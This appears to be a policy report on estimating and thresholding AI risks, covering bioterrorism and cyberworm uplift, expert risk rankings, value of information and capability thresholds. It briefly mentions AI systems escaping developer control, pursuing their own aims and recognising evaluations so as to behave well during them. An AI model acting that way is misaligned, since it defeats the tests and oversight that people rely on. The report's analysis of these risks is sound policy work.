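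The calculation therefore depends heavily on how many graduates would want to cause an epidemic. A laboratory trial can measure the change from 1% to 11%, but it can't measure a rate of 0.06 per million. Righetti calls the evidence on this rate poor and says security agencies may hold private data. In the table, the rate also doubles with AI for the two less specialised groups. If AI made people more able but no more willing, there would be about one attempt every ten years instead of one every five years.

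Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower than Righetti's, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers had already seen Righetti's figures and reasoning. A group that had not seen the report might have given quite different estimates.

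Righetti shows that a modest-sounding test result could correspond to a serious risk under plausible assumptions, but the report can't establish how large that risk is. Even if the yearly chance of an epidemic were 1%, a decade without one would be the most likely outcome, so we won't soon learn from experience whether the estimate was right.

It is also uncertain whether any model has reached the threshold. The Cambridge trial found no sign of such a rise among novices, but few people in either group completed the core tasks, and the trial tested separate tasks instead of a complete project. Newer models avoid some of the mistakes that hindered the trial's participants.

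### Worms built on elite exploits

Halstead and Righetti applied similar reasoning to worms, using the threshold described earlier, at which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers working alone to develop an elite exploit in three months. Their risk model combines attackers' ability, their willingness to release a worm and the damage it would cause. They based the damage figures on past attacks, estimating that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Worse versions of either might have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry could have done more damage if it had not contained an accidental off switch, which stopped it after seven hours.

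According to this model, crossing the threshold would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Halstead and Righetti also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters directly about the total risk in 2026. If AI crossed the threshold, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

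These increases are far smaller than the 250-fold rise in a lone hacker's chance of building a worm. One likely reason is that some states can already develop elite exploits, so much of the existing risk doesn't depend on lone hackers. If lone hackers accounted for 1% of today's risk, making them 250 times as dangerous would raise the total only about 3.5 times. Reporting only the effect on the least skilled attackers would greatly exaggerate the change in overall risk.

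Both methods suggest a large increase, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on how the question was asked. But the respondents had read an earlier version of Halstead and Righetti's report, and only 17 to 21 people took part in each round. They also disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release such a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. Halstead and Righetti advise treating the numbers as a guide to the order of magnitude.

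The estimates assume that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards. The median respondent thought that keeping the model on the developer's own service, with safeguards, would reduce the risk. The median respondent also thought that giving trusted defenders access four months before everyone else would reduce it, although several people doubted that four months would be long enough.

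The survey ended in January 2026, before Claude Mythos. The median expert expected AI to reach the threshold in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. The estimate of harm *if* AI crosses the threshold may still be useful, because it doesn't depend on when that happens. But it may need revising, since defenders now have much better AI than the respondents had seen.

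### Whether to ask for the total instead

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, questioned SaferAI's approach in a 2026 online exchange with Jakub Kryś, who helped develop it. Roger suspects that experts would predict damage better if SaferAI described a model to them in detail and simply asked how much harm to expect in a year. He would still want them to explain their reasoning, with calculations if they liked.

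His main argument is that attackers and defenders adapt. If AI makes an attack very profitable, many more criminals will try it. If losses become severe, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Attackers may also run out of easy victims. Experts can consider all of this when they predict a total, but SaferAI's formula treats its quantities as independent, so raising the chance of success doesn't automatically raise the number of attackers.

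In the ransomware example, the same benchmark score is consistent with very different amounts of damage. The formula gave $11.2 million a year with AI. If the higher profits attracted 200 groups instead of 130, the damage would be $17.3 million. If there were still 130 groups but companies improved their defences and cut an attack's chance of success to 0.07, it would be $5.5 million, less than before AI. If both happened, it would be $8.4 million.

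Roger also thinks that experts can learn little about a model such as Claude Mythos Preview from two benchmarks, when they could have much richer information. Kryś agrees that relying on the benchmarks is probably the method's main limitation. SaferAI is working on adding other evidence, including tests on simulated networks and records of incidents.

Kryś defends the narrow questions partly because experts told SaferAI that they were easier to reason about. He also points to studies, cited in a standard textbook on expert elicitation, in which detailed questions gave better estimates than a single broad one, though he notes that the studies are decades old and may not apply to AI. A breakdown also shows where the risk comes from, which a government needs to know when it chooses defences. SaferAI could model the links between quantities, but experts would have to estimate those links too,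 and poor estimates might make the result worse.

He adds that experts find it easier to agree on narrow questions. Roger calls this a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. SaferAI's formula then hides that disagreement, because its builders chose how to combine the steps. Kryś replies that experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions help ensure they all answer the same question. He concedes that averaging over different interpretations might be an advantage, and that SaferAI hasn't tested this.

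Roger is right that agreement on the parts is weak evidence about the whole. His objection is strongest for predictions of total damage over several years, because attackers and defenders have time to adapt. It is weaker for a question such as whether to protect companies' passwords or their backups first, because that can't be decided from a single total. Also, no one has shown that experts account for adaptation when they predict a total. They may just picture last year's attacks and add something for AI.

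Existing evidence doesn't show which method is more accurate. Asking directly is already common in biosecurity. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic and how certain AI capabilities would change it. Nobody can check those estimates soon, but forecasts of the Cambridge trial's results could be checked. Experts and superforecasters expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and 5% did. They were asked directly about a narrow outcome, so direct questions can also produce large errors.

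A fair comparison would use outcomes that become known within a year, such as the number of break-ins on a fixed set of decoy servers. Organisers could randomly divide cybersecurity experts into two groups, ask one to predict the total and the other to predict the separate quantities used to calculate it, and see which group's total was closer. They would need to repeat this for many outcomes, since either group could be closer once by luck.

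Kryś says SaferAI would like to ask both kinds of question and use the totals to find out where its breakdown is unrealistic, but has lacked the time and money. Adding a question about the total to an existing study would cost little. Experts should answer it before they see the formula's result, so that it doesn't influence them. If they expect $50 million in damage but their separate estimates multiply to $11 million, the organisers can ask what accounts for the difference. The formula may have left out many new attackers, or the experts may decide that their total was too high.

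## Ranking risks when the estimates are uncertain

SaferAI's and GovAI's estimates cover a handful of scenarios, and producing them took a lot of expert work. A government has to divide its money and attention among many more risks, including fraud, job losses and AI systems that escape human control, and most have no comparable estimate. It also has to decide which ones to measure next. A quick way to compare so many risks is to ask a large group of experts about all of them.

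### An expert ranking of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The core team, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, took its list of 24 risks from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into categories.

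The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the panels ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause over the next five years:

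| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | None, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion |

The full scale also covers harms that are hard to price, such as lost privacy and damage to democracy. A risk's severity score is the average level, weighted by probability. If an expert gives 50% to level 3, 30% to level 4 and 20% to level 5, that expert's score for the risk is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.7.

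Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", nobody adds safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest severity scores under business as usual:

| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
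|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception and hacking, whether they cause harm through misuse, an accident or the model's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems.

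Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The five were three of the risks in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable, and suppliers of computing power and data least vulnerable. Among industries, they rated information, national security and finance most exposed. But they gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues compare this with aviation, where passengers bear the danger and manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing it. However, airlines and manufacturers face binding standards and liability, while similar rules for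 AI are new or missing.

### How far to trust the order

The top five scores differ by only 0.05 points, so the study identifies a leading group but no clear top risk. Different experts also rated different risks (about 120 claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities and 68 of competitive dynamics), so a small gap between two risks may only reflect who rated them. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all 272 experts chose up to three top concerns from the whole list.

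The severity score also understates rare disasters because it treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose one risk is certain to cause a $50 million loss, which is level 3, and another has a 40% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe and otherwise causes almost no harm. The first scores 3.0 and the second scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, although the second has an expected loss of about $40 billion. This may have affected the real ranking. The experts gave AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with human ones, about a 17% chance of catastrophe. That is higher than for false information, yet misalignment is not in the top five.

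The top level combines very different outcomes. It counts $100 billion the same as a million deaths, whereas in Righetti's estimate for GovAI, $100 billion was equivalent to about 12,000 deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm.

Combining the probabilities into one total would be a mistake because the categories overlap. A single AI-designed pandemic, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%, only if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen.

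Even a perfect ranking of risks by size would not be enough to decide where to spend money. Suppose $1 billion could either cut a risk with $10 billion in expected harm by 5% or halve a risk with $4 billion in expected harm. The first option prevents $0.5 billion of harm and the second prevents $2 billion, so the smaller risk should come first. The experts did not estimate what any safeguard would cost or how well it would work. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, concludes that AI needs enforceable rules as well as voluntary action by developers. There are good arguments for that conclusion, but the severity ratings can't show which rules would help.

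The study is most useful for deciding which risks to examine more closely. If the experts exaggerated every risk to the same degree, their ranking would still be right, but any comparison with the cost of a safeguard would be wrong. They may well have exaggerated. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

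### The case against probabilities

Some critics would reject such numbers altogether, at least for the most extreme risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government must be able to justify its reasons to the public before it restricts what people do. In their view, no estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction meets this standard, because all three ways of justifying a probability fail:

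- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. There are no similar cases for AI extinction, and comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution are too loose.
- **A reliable theory.** Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has an equivalent model of technological progress and politics.
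- **Personal judgement.** In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%.

A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their estimates of rare risks either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an estimate below 1%. This forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But the error affects so few questions, and lowers the forecaster's score so little on each, that it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who believe AI is extremely powerful are more likely to study it.

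Most of this does not apply to ordinary cybercrime. There are many past cases to count, and investigators know the usual steps of an attack. Forecasters can predict next year's number of break-ins and find out whether they were right. Security firms have a commercial reason to exaggerate, but others can check their claims against loss records. In the CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) also considers cyber intrusions common and well enough understood to use probabilities.

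The objection is more persuasive when AI changes the pattern of attacks or when the attack is very rare. Past break-ins are little help in predicting what criminals will do with a much better model, and no worm has yet caused $100 billion in damage. The risk of an engineered epidemic is even harder to estimate because there is so little data on how many people would want to start one. The demand for a public explanation applies to every risk, but good records make it easier to meet.

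Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments respond to extinction risk with policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. This is a sound starting point, but as a general rule it would exclude any safeguard that is worthwhile only if the danger is real. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a prediction about an unprecedented situation. Declining to act on a risk also requires judging how likely it is, even if that judgement is never expressed as a number.

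### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn proposes recording how much experts don't know. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star and at most four do, so the probability of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. A single estimate of 1/3, based on the visible sides, would leave out this uncertainty. Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief", the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 "Plausibility", what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, and he treats the gap between them as ignorance.

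An expert can express this as three numbers that add up to one: evidence for, evidence against and ignorance. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The ordinary probability is the evidence for divided by the total evidence, (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3.

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. An expert who gives a catastrophe a 25% chance may have strong evidence on both sides (0.25, 0.75, 0) or hardly any evidence (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). More research may change the expert's view little in the first case, but could easily change it a lot in the second.

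Lohn borrows methods from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory to combine several experts' answers. Suppose an official asks two experts whether an AI agent will escape its developer's control within five years:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 14% |

If their evidence is independent, the official multiplies each of A's numbers by each of B's. The product counts as evidence for an escape if both numbers support one, or if one supports it and the other is ignorance:

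for: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.17

against: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.48

ignorance: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

conflict: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.20

The official must then decide what to do with the conflict. Yager's rule adds it to ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the other numbers. If both experts interpreted the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which resembles an average.

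| Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Yager's rule | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.19 | 0.62 |

Here the methods agree fairly well about the evidence for an escape but less well about how plausible one is. The wrong method can cause a serious error. Suppose ten experts each assign 0.15 to an escape, nothing to no escape, and 0.85 to ignorance. Their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%, if their evidence is independent, but it should stay at 15% if they all relied on the same paper. Experts on AI risk read much of the same research, so an official should be wary of any method that treats them as independent.

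Lohn accepts that the methods can give paradoxical results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. Belief and Plausibility also don't show directly whether a safeguard is worth its price. He therefore advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These extra questions take little effort and help to locate a disagreement. In the example, A and B disagree mainly about the evidence against an escape, so the official could begin by asking B what that evidence is.

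### What a new measurement is worth

A new evaluation is worth paying for only if its result could improve a decision, so ignorance alone does not justify one. Gekker and colleagues advise naming the decision that depends on a test before building it. The test's value of information is the improvement in decisions that people can expect from seeing its result.

Suppose a new model will cause $10 billion of harm with probability 0.2, and otherwise $0.1 billion. A safeguard that costs $1.5 billion would prevent all of it. Without the safeguard, the expected harm is:

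0.2 × $10 billion + 0.8 × $0.1 billion = $2.08 billion

That is more than $1.5 billion, so a government with no further information should buy the safeguard. If it could find out in advance which case it faced, it would buy the safeguard only in the dangerous one and accept the $0.1 billion of harm in the other:

0.2 × $1.5 billion + 0.8 × $0.1 billion = $0.38 billion

Perfect information therefore saves $1.5 billion − $0.38 billion = $1.12 billion on average. The saving depends heavily on the price of the safeguard:

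| Cost of safeguard | Best choice without information | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 billion | Buy | $0 |
| $0.5 billion | Buy | $0.32 billion |
| $1.5 billion | Buy | $1.12 billion |
| $3 billion | Don't buy | $1.40 billion |
| $12 billion | Don't buy | $0 |

At $0.05 billion, the safeguard costs less than the smaller harm, so the government would buy it whatever the test showed. At $12 billion, it costs more than the larger harm, so the government would never buy it. The risk is equally uncertain in every row, but a test is valuable only when its result could change the choice.

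No real test is perfect. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, which concerns public health, distinguish the value of perfect information from that of a specific study, and consider a study worthwhile if its own value exceeds its cost. Suppose an evaluation raises the alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. With the $1.5 billion safeguard, the government buys after an alarm, which happens 26% of the time, and otherwise doesn't. The average cost includes the harm from dangerous models that the test misses:

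0.26 × $1.5 billion + 0.02 × $10 billion + 0.72 × $0.1 billion ≈ $0.66 billion

The test is therefore worth about $0.84 billion. If it instead caught only half of dangerous models and raised a false alarm for 30% of safe ones, a clean result would lower the probability of danger from 20% to about 15%. The safeguard is worth buying whenever that probability is above about 14%, so the government would buy it after either result. The test would provide some information about the model but have no value for this decision. An evaluation could easily have this problem if models can recognise it and behave well during it.

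### When the starting probability is in doubt

These calculations begin with a probability, which is just what Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. An official can repeat them with several starting values and see whether the conclusion changes. For the $1.5 billion safeguard and the better of the two tests:

| Starting probability of the $10 billion harm | Best choice without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
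|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Don't buy | $170 million | $16 million |
| 20% | Buy | $1,120 million | $838 million |
| 50% | Buy | $700 million | $205 million |

People who disagree about whether to buy the safeguard can still agree to pay for the test. If the test cost $2 million, roughly the price of the Cambridge laboratory trial, it would be worth running at any of these probabilities. So the case for measuring a risk can be much stronger than the case for any particular estimate of it. Officials would still need to know the test's error rates and have the result before they decide.

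The same method can show which part of a risk estimate to study. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money* examined a programme in sub-Saharan Africa in which health workers watch patients take their HIV medicine. Research on the programme's cost was worth about $1.7 million, research on its effectiveness about $0.9 million, and research on the other groups of inputs nothing. For Righetti's bioterrorism estimate, better intelligence about attackers' intent could likewise be worth more than another laboratory trial.

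A test may have value beyond one decision, since other governments can use the results and their savings count too. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for organisations choosing AI projects, advises against a pilot whose information is worth less than it costs, unless someone states another reason for running it. A government could apply the same rule to evaluations. Continuing a series of measurements for future decisions would be a legitimate reason, but someone should have to say which decisions those might be.

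Forecasters use a looser version of the idea, measuring changes in belief instead of improvements in decisions. For *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters to find events that would change their minds about AI extinction, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would shift their views. A question scores low if the event would shift their views a lot but almost certainly won't happen. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites. Eight people are too few to settle which questions are best, and the interviews took a lot of work. *CruxBench* (2026) uses a similar measure to test whether AI models can write such questions.

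How informative evidence is also depends on whom it has to persuade. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compared people who were worried about extinction with sceptics. Theoretical arguments usually did not persuade the sceptics, who said they would change their views if they saw real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. The worried group generally found questions about alignment research more informative, but years of progress without such demonstrations would have reassured them too. If a policy needs support from both groups, a well-designed test for those capabilities is a good candidate for early funding.

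## Turning measurements into thresholds and rules

Officials benefit from deciding in advance how to respond to a test result. They can do this by setting a threshold, the level of a measured quantity at which an agreed response begins. The threshold and the response together form an if-then commitment: if a model reaches this level, the developer or the government takes this action.

For the insider at an infrastructure operator, the "if" was a 10% success rate on a network with certified security products. The "then" might be the developer's promise to offer such a model only to verified customers, and only once its safeguards stop 95% of hired attackers' attempts to misuse it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI call the measure of danger a key risk indicator and the measure of the safeguards a key control indicator. They want developers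 to set the two levels as a pair and use a risk model to explain why the safeguards are strong enough. A developer that can't reach the required safeguard level should pause development or release.

The commitment should also specify the test conditions, including the token budget. A model may fail an attack with 10 million tokens and complete it with 100 million, so a developer that doesn't commit to a budget can stay below the threshold by stopping the test early.

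### Five quantities a threshold can use

| Quantity | How measurable it is | How close it is to harm | How a developer could avoid the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good, even before training | Distant | Train just below the limit |
| Developer size | Very good, from company accounts | Very distant | Release the model through a smaller company |
| Capability | Moderate, and only with a finished model and good tests | Closer, but leaves out attackers and defences | Test with weak tools or a small budget |
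| Estimated risk | Poor, because experts disagree widely | Very close | Choose favourable assumptions |
| Observed harm | Mixed, because many incidents go unreported | Harm itself, but after the event | Avoid looking for incidents |

Most current rules set their thresholds by training compute, the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, so it knows early which rules apply. It learns what a model can do only after training, and how the model affects the public only after release, which is too late for a rule about, say, how to choose training data.

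Compute limits become less accurate over time. More efficient training lets developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a dangerous model may stay below the limit. More ordinary models will also exceed it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

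*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that no existing compute rule attaches a duty to inference, the computing power used to run a finished model. This matters because raising the token limit alone made the leading models' time horizon about seven times as long in AISI's cyber tests.

Limits based on revenue or staff numbers spare start-ups paperwork they can't afford. But Bommasani and colleagues caution against relying on general measures of company size. A small company can build an influential model, as China's DeepSeek did, and a huge company in another industry may only be trying out AI.

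The other quantities are closer to harm but harder to measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) gives the example of usage statistics, which may reflect risk well but are difficult to collect after release. Who does the measuring also matters. New York City let employers decide whether its law on automated hiring tools covered them. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found widespread "null compliance", in which hardly any employers publish anything and outsiders can't tell whether the others were required to.

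These weaknesses are a good reason to use several measurements in sequence. A regulator could use compute as a cheap first filter, require capability tests for models above a set limit, use risk estimates to choose the safeguards, and use harm reports to find what the filter missed. Bommasani and colleagues also conclude that compute works best as an initial filter. Under the EU's AI Act, the regulator can already consider benchmark results, or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models below the compute limit.

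### Deriving capability thresholds from risk

A capability threshold should correspond to some amount of risk, because otherwise nobody can explain why it was set at that level. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies first define a risk threshold, which states how much risk is too much. For example, it might say that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Companies would then use the risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on those.

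In the invented ransomware example from earlier, a model that solves the easy task adds $1.3 million a year in expected damage, and one that solves the medium task adds $5.2 million. If a government will accept at most $3 million in extra damage, solving the medium task becomes the capability threshold. The threshold stays valid until attackers or defences change enough to make the damage estimates obsolete.

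Koessler and colleagues do not recommend basing decisions directly on risk estimates, because the estimates are still unreliable. This is sensible, given that estimates from SaferAI's human and simulated experts sometimes differed by a factor of ten. An official relying on such estimates could justify either approving or blocking a model.

SaferAI nevertheless wants regulators to work towards thresholds stated as expected harm. Its post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* criticises thresholds such as OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to make biological or chemical weapons, because their wording is vague and because a capability threshold doesn't show how good the safeguards need to be. With a harm threshold, regulators can calculate this. If the medium-level model adds $5.2 million in damage and the limit is $3 million, the safeguards must prevent at least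 42% of the added harm (1 − 3/5.2).

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried this for cyberattacks. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and assumed how much a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview would add to that cost if anyone could use it online. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion in harm a year.

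The 1.5% is only an illustration. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, with the other inputs fixed, the permitted access would fall from about 7.5% to 0.75%. Anterola and colleagues chose the other inputs themselves. They took the $1 billion limit from California law, where it refers to damage from a single incident, and compared it with a yearly total.

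For these reasons, their proposed minimum threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it could complete all of The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, using at most 100 million tokens. No model had done so before 2026. To avoid reacting to one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to exceed zero. But a single success always meets this condition with the interval they chose. One success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%, and two give about 2.5%, so requiring at least 1% would be a better way to require a second success. Every leading model would now meet either version of the threshold, so choosing higher thresholds has become more urgent.

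The same approach produced no number for biological attacks, because Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too thin. For AI that automates AI research, they instead propose a threshold based on the speed of progress. An evaluator would establish the normal trend and check whether a new model breaks it. This avoids estimating harm, though a faster trend doesn't show how dangerous the resulting models are.

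### The nuclear and aviation precedents

Nuclear regulators once relied on qualitative arguments too. They held that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident, until experts realised in 1966 that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach them. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were unlikely enough, which required numbers. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic study of reactor safety to use probabilities.

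Critics attacked the study, and the commission withdrew its support for parts of it in 1979. But the study had found that small faults contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with small faults. The commission later adopted a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. If 400 reactors operated exactly at that limit, there would be one case every 25 years on average.

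Aviation uses a much smaller number. US and European regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies 100 million hours a year would have each such type of failure about once a decade.

*Quantitative AI risk assessment* presents the nuclear history as a reason to start estimating AI risk before the methods are good. The history supports that, because publishing the assumptions let others find the errors. It gives less support to using early estimates as legal limits, since the first nuclear estimates were unreliable.

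AI is also a harder case than reactors or aircraft. Engineers can test a valve or a jet engine for thousands of hours and calculate how often it fails. Reactors and aircraft keep much the same design for decades, whereas developers replace AI models within months. The harm from AI also depends on criminals, who look for ways around safety systems, and on victims' defences, which the developer doesn't control. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI agrees that loss of control differs from the nuclear case, and says SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to it. He is less sure that cyberattacks are as different, because researchers can at least describe plausible paths to harm.

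British safety regulators use a principle that would suit AI even without precise estimates. They treat a risk above an upper limit as intolerable, whatever the benefits. Below that limit, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Suppose a harm of size L will occur with probability p, and a safeguard removes a fraction r of it. The safeguard is worth its cost C if:

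p × r × L > C

C must include lost benefits as well as money spent. If a developer withholds a model that can find software flaws, for example, hospitals lose a tool for securing their networks. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the probability above which the safeguard pays for itself:

p > C / (r × L)

A cheap safeguard is therefore worth adopting at a much lower probability than an expensive one. In an invented example, a new model might enable a cyberattack that causes $20 billion in damage, and a government is considering three responses:

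| Response | Cost, lost benefits included | Harm removed | Better than doing nothing above | Best of the three above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor accounts more closely | $20 million | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Verify users of advanced cyber features | $200 million | 50% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Withhold the model for a year | $3 billion | 90% | 17% | 35% |

The last two columns differ because a government should compare each response with the next cheaper one, not just with doing nothing. Withholding the model costs $2.8 billion more than verifying users and removes a further 40% of the harm, so it is the better choice only if the probability is above $2.8 billion / (0.4 × $20 billion), or 35%. At 20%, withholding is still better than doing nothing, with a net benefit of $0.6 billion, but verification has a net benefit of $1.8 billion.

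Several thresholds, each with its own response, would work better in this example than a single threshold. Switching straight from no safeguards to a ban would be wasteful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) describes a similar system of risk tiers, with specific safeguards for each level of expected harm.

The rule treats $20 billion in losses as 20 times as bad as $1 billion. A government that especially wants to avoid catastrophes can give L a higher value, but should say so.

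### False alarms and missed dangers

No test separates dangerous models from safe ones perfectly. A low threshold puts needless restrictions on safe models, while a high one lets more of the dangerous models through. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and an evaluator can set the threshold at a test score of 20%, 40% or 60%. The last three columns show the average cost of errors per model, in millions of dollars, under three assumptions. The cost of missing a dangerous model is the loss the safeguard would have prevented, minus the cost of the safeguard.

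| Threshold | Dangerous models caught | Safe models restricted | Miss $5 billion, false alarm $0.5 billion | Miss $20 billion, false alarm $0.5 billion | Miss $5 billion, false alarm $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 40% | 205 | **280** | 1,105 |
| 40% | 80% | 15% | **168** | 468 | 505 |
| 60% | 50% | 3% | 264 | 1,014 | **331** |

The middle threshold is best under the first assumptions about how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed danger is four times as harmful as first assumed, the threshold should fall to 20%, even though 40% of safe models would then face restrictions. If a false alarm is six times as harmful as first assumed, the threshold should rise to 60%. The test is equally accurate in all three cases, so evaluators can't choose the threshold on technical grounds alone.

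The two errors harm different people. After a false alarm, the developer loses sales and its customers lose a useful tool. When a threshold misses a danger, much of the harm falls on people who never used the model, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack. Suppose a developer expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. In the earlier example, verifying users was worthwhile for society above a probability of 2%, but it would be worthwhile for this developer only above 20%.

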